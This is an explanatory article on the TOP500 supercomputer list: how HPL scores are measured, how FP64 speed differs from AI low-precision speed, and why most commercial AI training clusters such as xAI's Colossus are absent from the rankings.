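# Commercial AI training clusters and the TOP500 supercomputer list

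## What the TOP500 measures and how a machine gets onto it

The TOP500 ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers by their speed on one test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), in which a machine solves a very large system of linear equations. The list has appeared twice a year since June 1993. Research centres own seven of the top ten machines. Companies that develop AI now build training clusters of a broadly similar design, in which thousands of AI chips share a fast network so that they can train one model together. A few of these clusters are on the TOP500, including Microsoft's Eagle at No. 7, but most are not, in large part because of how the list works.

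The list gives speeds in floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. A petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ such operations per second, and an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸.

### Who compiles the list, and from what

From 1986, Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim published yearly counts of the large vector computers each manufacturer had installed. By 1993 supercomputers had become too varied for these counts to mean much, as TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives* explains, so the TOP500 began ranking individual machines by measured speed instead. Its present editors are Martin Meuer, Erich Strohmaier, Jack Dongarra and Horst D. Simon. Dongarra introduced the Linpack benchmark and still collects the results.

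A new edition of the list comes out each June at the ISC High Performance conference and each November at the SC conference in the United States. The newest, the 68th, is dated 16 November 2026. TOP500 (2026) reported that its top ten had not changed since June and that only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest ever. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China, is No. 1 with 2.198 exaflop/s. The machine in 500th place reached 2.857 petaflop/s, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026).

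Since 1993 the TOP500 editors have compiled the list from data that sites and vendors submit, rather than measuring the machines themselves. Submissions were first made through a questionnaire and now go through a web form, which asks for the manufacturer, site, year of installation, field of use, processors and memory. The deadlines for a November list are 24 October for new systems and 1 November for improved HPL results, and the machine must be in place by 1 November.

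Submission to the TOP500 is voluntary. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) named China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois as sites that choose to stay off the list, even where they run HPL while testing a new machine. LineShine's debut in June 2026 was a Chinese exception, and no other big Chinese system has followed it. Absence from the list is therefore weak evidence about what an organisation owns, and this was true of scientific machines well before AI companies began to build at this scale.

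Each entry is also a single machine. The Italian energy company Eni holds sixth place with one system and eighth with another, and the list does not combine them. A company with twenty large clusters could have twenty entries, but the ranking would not show their combined performance.

### How HPL works

HPL is a program that solves Ax = b, where A is an n-by-n table of random numbers, b is a given column of n numbers, and x is the column of n unknowns. The operator chooses n. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends the largest problem that fits in memory, with about 80% of the memory as a rule of thumb. Each entry of A takes 8 bytes, so a small cluster with one gigabyte of memory could use an n of about 10,000. A larger n helps the score because doubling n requires four times as many numbers to be stored and moved but eight times as many operations, so the processors spend less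 of the run waiting for data.

The machine next solves the system by LU factorisation, a systematic version of the elimination taught in school for two or three equations. It subtracts multiples of the first equation from all the others to remove the first unknown from them, then uses the second equation to remove the second unknown from those below it, and so on. This produces two triangular tables, L and U, from which the program calculates the unknowns one at a time. Before each elimination step, the program swaps rows so that it divides by the largest available number, which keeps rounding errors from growing. The TOP500 rules require this row swapping, called "partial pivoting".

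At step k, the program updates about (n − k)² entries, with one multiplication and one subtraction for each. Summing 2(n − k)² over all n steps gives roughly (2/3)n³ operations. Solving the triangular systems at the end takes only on the order of n² operations, which is negligible when n is in the millions.

Then comes the accuracy check. The program puts its answer back into the equations and computes a scaled error:

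‖Ax − b‖ / (ε · (‖A‖ · ‖x‖ + ‖b‖) · n)

The double bars stand for the size of a table or column, and ε is 2⁻⁵³, the relative rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic. A run of the standard program passes if the result is below 16, and its score is (2/3)n³ divided by the time taken. SCC23's *HPL rules and validation*, a guide for a student cluster competition, gives a small example in which a run with n = 102,144 took 515 seconds, for a score of 1.38 teraflop/s (1.38 × 10¹² operations per second). The scaled error was 0.002.

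The same calculation works for LineShine, the fastest machine on the list. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) give its n as 37,647,359. The cube of n is about 5.34 × 10²², and two thirds of that is 3.56 × 10²² operations. At 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, the run lasted about 16,200 seconds, or 4.5 hours. The table A alone filled 11.3 petabytes, about 250 gigabytes for each of the machine's 45,360 processors. If LineShine drew its listed 42.2 megawatts throughout, the run used about 190 megawatt-hours. By the same arithmetic, El Capitan, the No. 2 system, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, needed a little over an hour and a half, and Eagle needed about half an hour.

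HPL keeps processors busy because its work is regular and consists almost entirely of multiplying large blocks of numbers. TOP500's *About* page says that no other realistic application gets as close to a machine's theoretical limit, and that a TOP500 rank doesn't indicate performance on other applications. On HPCG, a companion benchmark that depends far more on moving data than on arithmetic, LineShine reaches 22 petaflop/s, one hundredth of its HPL score. The page defends HPL on the practical grounds that it runs on almost any machine, has scaled across twelve orders of magnitude of speed, and exposes machines too unstable to finish it.

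### Rmax and Rpeak

Each entry lists two speeds. Rmax is the best speed the machine reached on HPL, and it decides the rank. Rpeak is the theoretical maximum speed of the chips, calculated by multiplying the number of processor cores by the clock rate and by the number of 64-bit operations a core can finish per clock cycle. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores at 1.55 gigahertz, and its Rpeak of 2.736 exaflop/s corresponds to 128 operations per core per cycle.

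The ratio of Rmax to Rpeak is the share of a machine's theoretical speed that it reached in a real calculation. It was about 80% for LineShine, 64% for El Capitan and 66% for Eagle. These percentages are slightly imprecise because Rpeak assumes the advertised clock rate (TOP500, 2026), and many processors run faster than that part of the time. The distinction between Rmax and Rpeak matters for any comparison with AI clusters because manufacturers usually quote peak figures. Comparing one machine's advertised peak with another's Rmax overstates the first machine's relative speed. LineShine's peak is 24% above its own Rmax, and El Capitan's is 56% above.

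### Why an "AI exaflop" is not a TOP500 exaflop

The larger difference is in numerical precision. HPL uses FP64, arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant decimal digits. Simulations of weather, materials or nuclear weapons often need that much precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, so AI companies mostly train and run models in low precision, meaning 16 bits or fewer, where a number may carry only two or three significant digits.

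Low-precision arithmetic is faster partly because multipliers for short numbers take up much less of a chip than those for long numbers, so a designer can fit in many more. The same memory connection also delivers four 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to deliver one 64-bit number. When a company announces a cluster's "AI exaflops", it is normally counting low-precision operations at theoretical peak, whereas Rmax and Rpeak count only FP64 operations.

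A companion benchmark, HPL-MxP, partly measures the gap. The machine does the computationally intensive factorisation in low precision, then refines the rough answer until it is as accurate as an HPL answer. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025) describes the method in detail. The results form a separate ranking and do not affect a machine's place in the TOP500.

The June 2026 figures in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) include these four machines, the last of which belongs to the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank:

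| Machine | HPL, exaflop/s | HPL-MxP, exaflop/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| El Capitan | 1.742 | 16.7 | 9.6 |
| JUPITER Booster | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9 |
| CHIE-4 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 |

(El Capitan's ratio uses an earlier HPL score; its current one is 1.809.)

The ratio between the two kinds of exaflop varies with how a chip's designers divided its area between high- and low-precision arithmetic. LineShine, which has no separate accelerator chips, gains little from low precision and drops from first place on the TOP500 to fourth on HPL-MxP. CHIE-4 uses NVIDIA's B200, a chip for AI work, and climbs from 21st to seventh. When LineShine took the top spot, experts told Reuters that the result did not make it the world's fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026). The table supports their view, although HPL-MxP tests equation solving and is only an approximate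 guide to how fast a machine trains a model.

### What the rules allow

The submission rules require the calculation to take (2/3)n³ operations, apart from lower-order terms, in full 64-bit precision, and they exclude three shortcuts by name. The first is Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations. Because the score assumes the standard count, it would include operations that a machine using Strassen's method never performed. The second is the approach of HPL-MxP, which calculates in low precision and then refines the result. The third is software that imitates floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic, which might otherwise let a chip with little FP64 hardware get a high score.

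According to TOP500's FAQ, the accuracy requirement implies 64-bit arithmetic, but HPL-MxP reaches the same accuracy while doing most of its work in 16 bits or fewer. The rules therefore have to ban refinement explicitly, so that a machine qualifies only if it does the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic.

The rules are much looser about what counts as one system. The project has never defined "supercomputer". In practice, any set of processors that can work together on a single HPL problem counts as one system, provided it is general-purpose, meaning it can solve a range of scientific problems, and persistent. The editors exclude any system "assembled to run a Linpack benchmark only", so a company could not temporarily connect several clusters just to claim a record.

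No clause forbids an owner from submitting only part of a machine or specifies what share of it must take part in the run. The editors do accept parts. The University of Bristol has separate entries for phase 1 and phase 2 of Isambard-AI, and Paderborn University's entry is named "Otus (GPU only)". An Rmax therefore shows that the owner had at least that much FP64 speed in one place on the day of the run, but the owner may have had more hardware in the same building.

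TOP500 also limits the machines at a vendor's own sites to 5% of that vendor's total installed performance, to keep its market statistics accurate. The editors evidently do not apply this limit in a way that excludes a cloud company's own machine, because the list includes Eagle and names Microsoft Azure as both its manufacturer and its site.

The editors check entries only lightly. They compare sources, pick a random sample of entries and ask whoever supplied the data to put them in touch with the site. They may also verify a result independently or remove an entry, and their decision is final. Where a measurement is missing, TOP500's description of the list allows substitutes, such as the score of the next smaller system of the same model. This could help with a standard product if someone has already measured another system of the same model, but not with a one-off cluster whose owner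 discloses no details.

### What an AI cluster needs

An AI cluster can appear on the TOP500 only if its owner chooses to run HPL and submit the result. The owner has to take all or much of the machine off paying work for the tuning and the run, and publish its location, chips and size.

The cluster must also be fast enough in FP64 to beat the machine in 500th place. This is easy with chips of the generation used in Eagle. Eagle scored about 39 teraflop/s for each of its 14,400 NVIDIA H100 chips, and at that rate about 75 chips would have cleared the November 2026 threshold. Newer AI chips with weak FP64 are needed in larger numbers to reach the same score, so a cluster of them can rank far lower on the TOP500 than it would on AI performance.

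## The commercial AI systems that are on the list

Microsoft owns the largest commercial AI system on the TOP500. Its cloud business, Azure, had clusters of AI chips on the list by June 2021. Four of them took places 26 to 29 in that edition, each with 16.59 petaflop/s, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Azure enters the Top10 in the TOP500 supercomputer rankings*. They were in four regions of the world, and customers could rent them on demand. The identical scores suggest that Microsoft built all four to the same design and possibly measured only one. In November 2021, a larger Azure cluster, Voyager-EUS2, entered at No. 10 with 30.05 petaflop/s.

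The list doesn't give the number of AI chips in a machine, but readers who know the server design can calculate it from the "cores" column. That column adds the cores of the ordinary processors to the compute units inside the AI chips. A Voyager server has 96 processor cores and eight NVIDIA A100s (the generation before the H100), each with 108 compute units, for a total of 960. Voyager's 253,440 cores therefore correspond to 264 servers and 2,112 A100s.

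### Eagle

Eagle entered the list at No. 3 in November 2023 with 561.2 petaflop/s, almost 19 times Voyager's score. Its score hasn't changed, but it has fallen to No. 7 because El Capitan, JUPITER Booster, LineShine and Eni's HPC7 have since scored higher.

An Eagle server has 96 processor cores and eight H100s with 132 units each, for a total of 1,152 cores if each unit counts as one. The 2,073,600 cores that Meuer and colleagues list for Eagle correspond to 1,800 servers and 14,400 H100s, which matches the chip count Microsoft has given. TOP500 listed only 1,123,200 cores in November 2023. Counting 66 units per H100 instead of 132 gives exactly that figure for the same 1,800 servers, so the machine did not grow.

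The size of the HPL problem provides a second check. Eagle's run used a matrix with 11,796,480 rows and columns (n), which took up 1.11 petabytes, or about 77 gigabytes per chip across 14,400 chips. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the matrix filled nearly all of it. At 561.2 petaflop/s, a problem of that size takes about 1,950 seconds.

Eagle's yield of about 39 teraflop/s of HPL per H100 includes the small contribution of the ordinary processors. Yield is still more useful for comparing clusters than the share of Rpeak reached, because owners do not all calculate Rpeak the same way. An H100 cluster owned by the Indian cloud company Yotta yielded about 42 teraflop/s per H100, only 7% more than Eagle, yet it reached 82% of its Rpeak while Eagle reached 66% (561.2 of 846.84 petaflop/s). The difference in share is larger because Yotta's Rpeak works out at 51 teraflop/s per chip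 and Eagle's at almost 59.

At that yield, a company with 1,000 H100s on one network could expect around 39 petaflop/s, which would have put it roughly in the low sixties on the June 2026 list.

### How much of Microsoft's hardware the entry covers

Eagle's entry covers only part of a larger machine. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, told Microsoft's Build conference in May 2024 that the 14,400 H100s were "just a fraction of the ultimate scale of that supercomputer", according to Data Center Dynamics. He did not give a total, and the "ultimate scale" could include hardware that Microsoft added after it ran HPL.

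Partial entries are not unusual. On the same November 2023 list, Argonne National Laboratory's Aurora took second place with a run on half of the machine. TOP500 disclosed this in its summary of the list but described Eagle only as a system in the Azure cloud. Argonne later submitted a run on far more of Aurora, which is now listed at 1.012 exaflop/s, but Microsoft has never updated Eagle's entry.

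Lack of time may have been one reason. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Azure Eagle is a Paradigm Shifting Cloud Supercomputer* (2023) repeated a social-media report that Microsoft's benchmarking team had only three days with the machine before customers got access. If so, the team had little chance to tune the run, and 561.2 petaflop/s is probably somewhat below what those 14,400 chips could have reached.

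Russinovich also said that Microsoft was by then deploying the equivalent of five Eagles every month. That would add 72,000 H100s and 2.8 exaflop/s of HPL a month, or 864,000 H100s and about 34 exaflop/s a year. At that rate, Microsoft would have needed seven months to pass the combined score of all 500 machines on the November 2026 list, which is 19.57 exaflop/s according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

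The sum is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it rests on a company's claim in a 2024 conference speech. Russinovich gave a monthly rate at one moment and did not promise to sustain it for a year. The word "equivalent" may cover other chips, counted as H100s according to their AI speed rather than their FP64 speed. The hardware was also going into many data centres, so Microsoft could not have run HPL across all of it as one system. Data Center Dynamics was sceptical of another claim in the speech, that "our AI system" was now orders of magnitude bigger. It pointed out that Eagle's score had not changed on that month's list, and concluded that Russinovich probably meant Azure's total capacity.

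Even if the claim was greatly exaggerated, it is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's later entries. At the same conference, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, described a newly deployed supercomputer much larger than the one that trained GPT-4. Scott gave no numbers but compared the new machine to a whale and the older one to an orca. No Microsoft system faster than Eagle has appeared on the list since. The company submitted Reindeer, built in 2024, which was No. 57 in June 2026 with 45.59 petaflop/s. Its core count implies 960 H200s (an H200 is an H100 with more memory). Microsoft would have installed that many in less than half a day at a rate of 72,000 chips a month.

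### Eos

NVIDIA's Eos is a similar case. It entered the list in November 2023 at No. 9 with 121.4 petaflop/s. Each Eos server has 112 processor cores and eight H100s, so its 485,888 cores come to 416 servers and 3,328 H100s. NVIDIA itself published a larger number for Eos the same month.

That month NVIDIA also published results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a machine takes to train a standard model to a set quality. NVIDIA's *Acing the Test* describes Eos as a supercomputer with 10,752 H100s. Eos completed a test based on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in 3.9 minutes, down from NVIDIA's previous record of 10.9 minutes.

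The Eos HPL run cannot have used all 10,752 chips in any normal way. That would put the score at only 11 teraflop/s per H100, less than a third of Eagle's yield, while 3,328 chips would put it at 36.5, close to Eagle's. The run's matrix would also have filled only about 22 gigabytes of memory on each of 10,752 chips, compared with 72 on each of 3,328, and anyone trying for a good HPL score fills most of the memory. The entry therefore covers about 31% of the machine that NVIDIA called Eos in its MLPerf results. At the same yield, all 10,752 chips would have scored about 390 petaflop/s, enough for fifth place instead of ninth.

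NVIDIA and Microsoft also made a joint MLPerf submission in that round, using 10,752 H100s in Azure. NVIDIA reports a time of 4.01 minutes, compared with 3.92 for its own machine. ServeTheHome noted that this run, too, used only part of Microsoft's machine. The November 2023 TOP500 listed Eagle at 4.6 times the speed of Eos, but the two were within 3% of each other on a real AI training task with equal numbers of chips. The TOP500 gap mostly reflects how many chips each company used in its HPL run.

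NVIDIA went on to larger training runs. Salvator's *Scaling to New Heights* reports one on 11,616 H100s in the following year's MLPerf round, again in connection with Eos. The TOP500 still listed Eos at its original 121.4 petaflop/s in June 2026, when it ranked No. 23.

### Other commercial AI entries

Most of the other commercial AI systems near the top of the list belong to companies that rent out AI chips, and few belong to companies known for training leading models. The table shows a selection from the June 2026 list. The chip counts are calculated from the core counts, as for Eagle. The calculation for Israel-1 uses 66 units per H100, the count that TOP500 first applied to Eagle. The B200, from the generation after the H100, has 148 units.

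| Owner and system | Type of owner | AI chips | Rank, June 2026 | HPL, petaflop/s | Teraflop/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, ISEG2 | AI cloud | 4,992 H200 | 15 | 202.4 | 40.5 |
| Core42, Maximus-02 | AI cloud | 5,120 H200 | 18 | 156.1 | 30.5 |
| NHN Cloud, NIPA-CL1 | AI cloud | 4,096 B200 | 20 | 137.4 | 33.5 |
| SoftBank, CHIE-4 | Telecoms | 4,088 B200 | 21 | 135.4 | 33.1 |
| NVIDIA, Eos | Chip vendor | 3,328 H100 | 23 | 121.4 | 36.5 |
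| Samsung, SSC-24 | Manufacturer | 2,496 H100 | 25 | 106.2 | 42.5 |
| Yotta, Shakti Cloud | AI cloud | 2,016 H100 | 32 | 84.3 | 41.8 |
| NVIDIA, Israel-1 | Chip vendor | 936 H100 | 59 | 41.5 | 44.3 |
| Telus, Sovereign AI Factory | Telecoms | 504 H200 | 95 | 22.7 | 45.1 |

Each of these clusters has at most about a third as many chips as Eagle's entry. Several owners have more than one entry. Core42, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, also has a cluster of AMD chips in Buffalo, New York, at No. 24 and two machines in Abu Dhabi at Nos. 46 and 47. SoftBank has two H100 clusters at Nos. 28 and 30, and NHN Cloud, a South Korean company, has a second B200 cluster at No. 40. NVIDIA's Selene, from 2020, was still No. 45.

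The last column shows that rank only loosely follows the amount of hardware. Core42's Maximus-02 has more H200s than Nebius's ISEG2 but ranks three places lower because it got a quarter less performance from each chip. With ISEG2's yield per chip, Maximus-02 would have scored about 208 petaflop/s and ranked above ISEG2. The difference is probably due to the network and the time spent on tuning. The B200 figures have a different explanation. NVIDIA designed the B200 to be much faster than the H100 at AI work, but both B200 clusters in the table yield less per chip on HPL than the H100-based Eagle.

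The November 2026 list changed this picture only a little. One newcomer was CTyun HPC, a China Telecom cloud system with Chinese processors and accelerators. ServerNews called it one of the most interesting new entries. A system now needs 22.74 petaflop/s to enter the top hundred, which is the score of Telus's machine.

### Company machines built for simulation

A company-owned system on the list is not necessarily an AI cluster. Two of the three in the top ten, HPC7 (No. 6, 571.5 petaflop/s) and HPC6 (No. 8, 477.9 petaflop/s), belong to the oil and gas company Eni. Oil and gas companies use such computers mainly to turn seismic measurements into images of the rock underground and to simulate how oil and gas move through it, which requires more numerical precision than training a neural network. Eni chose chips that suit this work. HPC6 uses the same AMD accelerator as Frontier, the No. 3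 system, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and HPC7 uses the same accelerator as El Capitan.

The chips do not always show whether a system is an AI cluster, however. ExxonMobil's Discovery 6, at No. 17, has NVIDIA chips that combine a processor and an H100-type accelerator. Harpia, owned by the Brazilian oil company Petrobras and ranked No. 37, has ordinary H100s like Eagle's. Either machine could train a neural network of moderate size. Their owners' businesses distinguish them from the clusters in the table, but a few cases will always be arguable. Samsung, for example, could use SSC-24 for chip design as well as for AI.

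The TOP500's categories are of little help in identifying commercial AI systems. The list puts Eagle, Eni's machines and Samsung's under "Industry", but Nebius, Yotta, Telus and Core42's Maximus-02 under "Others" and NHN Cloud under "Vendor". Anyone who counts "Industry" entries to measure commercial AI will therefore include oil companies and miss several AI clouds.

Eastmoney's *TOP500新增28套超算* counts 146 industrial systems on the November 2026 list, down from 258 in November 2021, and classes only two of the new systems as industrial. Companies are submitting fewer systems, but much of the decline comes from older Chinese and service-provider clusters without AI chips dropping off the list, so it does not show that companies are building fewer large computers.

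### What owners gain by submitting

Chip vendors benefit from the publicity, and NVIDIA uses it openly. In June 2026 NVIDIA announced that its technology ran 81% of the TOP500 and 90% of the systems new to the list, and cited this as evidence that customers prefer machines built for both AI and simulation. The 81% includes computers whose only NVIDIA technology is networking equipment. NVIDIA's graphics chips were in 238 systems, a little under half of the list.

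NVIDIA's own machines on the list also demonstrate its products. Eos is listed as "Eos NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD", after the ready-made cluster design that NVIDIA sells, and its entry links to that product's page. Israel-1 runs on Spectrum-X, NVIDIA's version of Ethernet, whereas most of the large AI clusters on the list use InfiniBand, a more specialised type of network. A good HPL score helps NVIDIA persuade buyers that Ethernet can handle this kind of work.

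Cloud companies also have a commercial reason to be on the list. Microsoft's entries use the names under which customers rent the hardware, such as "Microsoft NDv5" for Eagle. A high rank is evidence to scientists and engineers that a rented machine can do the work of a national laboratory's, the selling point ServeTheHome stressed when Eagle appeared. Microsoft's Russinovich was still citing Eagle's third place in a keynote six months later. Nebius and Yotta probably have more to gain than Microsoft, since fewer customers know them and a measured result is a cheap way to show that a large cluster exists and works.

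A system with a modest score can also be called the most powerful in its country. In November 2025, HPE advertised two "sovereign AI factories" as the most powerful systems in Canada and Central Asia, in a press release that MEA Tech Watch reprinted as *Three HPE-built exascale systems sweep list of world's fastest* (2025). "Sovereign" here means that a country's data and computing stay under its own control. The Canadian system, which HPE built for Telus, has about 500 chips.

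## Why most AI companies' clusters are missing

The best-known missing cluster is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its Grok models. xAI chose the site in June 2024 and had 100,000 H100s there by early September. xAI's *Building the Future of Intelligence in Memphis* says construction took four months, although others had predicted 24.

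The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the cluster had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s by February 2025, and xAI added 30,000 B200s that July. The total is now 276,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses a mix of AI chips as the number of H100s with the same low-precision speed. xAI, the owner, is now called SpaceXAI, and in May 2026 another AI company, Anthropic, signed an agreement to use the whole site.

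### The score Colossus never submitted

The original 100,000 chips would have scored about 3.9 exaflop/s on HPL at Eagle's yield of about 39 teraflop/s per H100. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood estimates 3.8. Both figures are more than twice the 1.742 exaflop/s that put El Capitan in first place in November 2024, and well above LineShine's current 2.198. The 200,000 chips of February 2025 would have scored about 7.8 exaflop/s.

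Other published figures differ because the H100 has two FP64 speeds. heise online's *xAI has apparently completed the world's fastest supercomputer* gives a theoretical 3.4 exaflop/s, which counts only the ordinary arithmetic units, at 34 teraflop/s per chip. The H100's matrix-multiplication units, which HPL can use, are about twice as fast. *Colossus versus El Capitan*, on John D. Cook's blog, counts these units and arrives at about 6 exaflop/s. Eagle's measured yield lies between the two speeds.

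The main objection to the estimate is that Colossus may not have been one machine. Its first 100,000 chips sat in four halls of 25,000, and Lockwood repeats a rumour that xAI did not design the halls to run as a single system. Epoch AI quotes a February 2025 report of "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs", which is some evidence against the rumour, though the GPUs may have been split among several jobs. Even if the rumour is true, a single hall would have scored about 0.98 exaflop/s, enough for fourth place in November 2024 and sixth place now.

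### Colossus and El Capitan compared

Colossus hardly needs FP64, so comparing it in low precision is fairer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that El Capitan had 22% of the theoretical 16-bit speed of the 200,000-chip Colossus, equivalent to about 44,000 H100s. On HPL, El Capitan's current 1.809 exaflop/s equals about 46,000 H100s at the speed per chip that Eagle achieved.

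The two results are so close because El Capitan's chips happen to perform like H100s on both measures. Its 11,340,000 listed cores correspond to 45,000 AMD MI300A chips, each with 24 processor cores and 228 compute units. Its speed per chip is about 40 teraflop/s on HPL and a little under one petaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, nearly the same as an H100's. For clusters of that generation, a missing HPL score is fairly easy to estimate and would have been a reasonable guide to AI speed, but neither is true of many newer clusters.

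### Other large clusters that are missing

Colossus is no longer among the largest AI sites. The table lists one current site for each of several companies, with sizes from Epoch AI. None of these sites has a TOP500 entry.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
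| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | Possibly Google DeepMind | 637,000 |

These are data centres, which may hold more than one cluster. Epoch AI generally groups buildings less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network joins them, so the figures are upper limits for what an owner could submit as one system. The figures also change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, Abilene had 509,000 H100-equivalents in late October 2026 and doubled to its present size in early November. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, put SpaceXAI's expected total at 1.44 million chips.

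Microsoft belongs partly in this group. It has Eagle on the list, but not its Fairwater site in Atlanta, with 769,000 H100-equivalents.

### Reasons that observers have proposed

Companies do not typically give reasons for staying off the list, as John D. Cook remarks on his blog. At the SC25 conference, even Strohmaier, one of the TOP500's editors, said of the list's slowing growth that "we don't have proof of what is actually the reason" (Lockwood, *SC'25 recap*, 2025). The reasons below are therefore mostly inferences by outsiders, and they fit some companies much better than others.

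Pilz and colleagues argue that cloud companies have little incentive to submit to the TOP500, because they can promote their machines in blog posts instead. xAI, for example, got much of the publicity of first place for Colossus without a TOP500 entry. Fortune (2024) quoted Musk's announcement that it was "the most powerful AI training system in the world", and heise online wrote that it would probably lead the list if xAI ran the benchmark. xAI also built Colossus for its own models, so it had no scientific customers to impress, and neither did Meta. This second reason is weaker for Google and Amazon, which rent computers to scientists and engineers, just as Microsoft does.

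Pilz and colleagues also point out that running HPL takes chips and engineers away from more profitable work. The run itself is cheap. Eagle's took about half an hour, and the time grows with the square root of the number of chips if the matrix fills the memory, so a run on 100,000 H100s would take about 86 minutes. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus at that size at $5.3 billion, or about $150,000 an hour over an assumed four-year life. One run would have used about $215,000 worth of machine time.

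Preparation costs more because engineers have to find faulty parts, tune the software and repeat failed runs. Using all of Colossus for three days, the time Microsoft's team reportedly had with Eagle, would have cost about $11 million. That is only 0.2% of the machine's price, but the delay may have mattered more to xAI, which Lockwood notes started training just 19 days after the first rack arrived. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, likewise calls HPL a "distraction" for the owners of private clusters. The effort probably does deter companies, mainly because they expect so little in return. Owners could reduce the cost by testing a small part of a cluster, as NVIDIA did with Eos.

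Secrecy is a better explanation for some companies than for others. According to Pilz and colleagues, companies often keep the number and size of their largest systems vague so that competitors learn less about their strategy. Google fits this description, since Epoch AI has to infer which chips are at Pryor and lists the user as speculative. But Musk announced the chip count of Colossus, and a SpaceX stock-market filing gives the number of chips and megawatts in the first phases of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* records that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in an interview that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. For these systems, a TOP500 entry would have revealed little more about size, but it would have shown the benchmark performance per chip, and a low figure could suggest a poor network.

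Perhaps some clusters would do badly on HPL. Each elimination step has to wait for the one before it, and John D. Cook's blog explains that near the end of a run, when the steps are small, speed depends heavily on how quickly messages cross the network. Crashes are also a problem because a standard HPL run has to start again after a fault, whereas training software can save its progress and resume.

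These are real difficulties for a machine with 100,000 chips, but there is no direct evidence that they stopped xAI from submitting Colossus. Colossus uses NVIDIA's Spectrum Ethernet switches, the same family as in Israel-1, which got a very good HPL yield, though with fewer than a thousand chips. Training a large model also requires frequent communication between thousands of chips. At most, a weak network explains why an owner has not submitted a whole site, but not why it hasn't submitted even one hall of it.

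Scientific centres have stayed off the list for reasons unrelated to AI. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications declined to submit Blue Waters, a large scientific machine opened in 2013, because its managers considered HPL a poor measure of useful work. The Next Platform reported in 2021 that two Chinese machines, one of them generally taken to be Sunway OceanLight, had passed an exaflop/s on HPL. Their owners never submitted the results. Dongarra said Chinese colleagues told him they were not permitted to share such information, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. Pilz and colleagues suspect that the aim was to avoid scrutiny and US sanctions.

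### Chips with little FP64 hardware

The remaining explanation is that many AI chips are slow at FP64, the arithmetic HPL requires. This is a much better explanation for clusters built since 2025 than for Colossus, where it is clearly wrong because the H100 is good at FP64.

The table gives makers' theoretical peak speeds for multiplying matrices. The H100's FP64 speed comes from *Ozaki Scheme II* (Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura, 2025), and the B200's speeds come from *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026). *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) quotes NVIDIA's figures for the B300 and its successor, Rubin. The 8-bit speeds of the H100 and of Google's AI chip, the TPU v7, were calculated from Epoch AI's conversions into H100-equivalents.

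| Chip | FP64, teraflop/s | 8-bit, teraflop/s | 8-bit speed ÷ FP64 speed | 100,000 chips at peak FP64, exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 67 | 1,980 | 30 | 6.7 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 40 | 4,500 | 113 | 4.0 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 1.2 | 5,000 | 4,200 | 0.12 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 | 17,500 | 530 | 3.3 |
| Google TPU v7 | No published figure | 4,600 | – | – |

The B300 has the same basic architecture as the B200, but NVIDIA rebalanced its matrix units in favour of 4-bit arithmetic, and its FP64 speed fell by 97%. Even at an impossible 100% of their theoretical speed, 100,000 B300s could add at most 0.12 exaflop/s to an HPL score, about what Eos scored with 3,328 H100s. Reaching 500th place on the November 2026 list would take nearly 2,400 B300s, compared with about 75 H100s.

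The ordinary processors in the servers would add to this. In NVIDIA's GB300 design, every two B300s share an Arm processor with an FP64 peak of about 3.5 teraflop/s, more than the two B300s combined. With those processors included, 100,000 B300s could reach at most about 0.3 exaflop/s, still less than a tenth of the estimate for the same number of H100s.

In the summer of 2026, Colossus 2 had eleven times the AI compute of the original 100,000-chip Colossus, but its HPL score would have been about the same. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site had about 110,000 B200s and 330,000 B300s, together equivalent to 1,112,000 H100s. The B200s would score about 3.6 exaflop/s at 33 teraflop/s each, the yield of the B200 clusters on the TOP500. The B300s would add at most 0.4 exaflop/s, leaving aside the CPUs.

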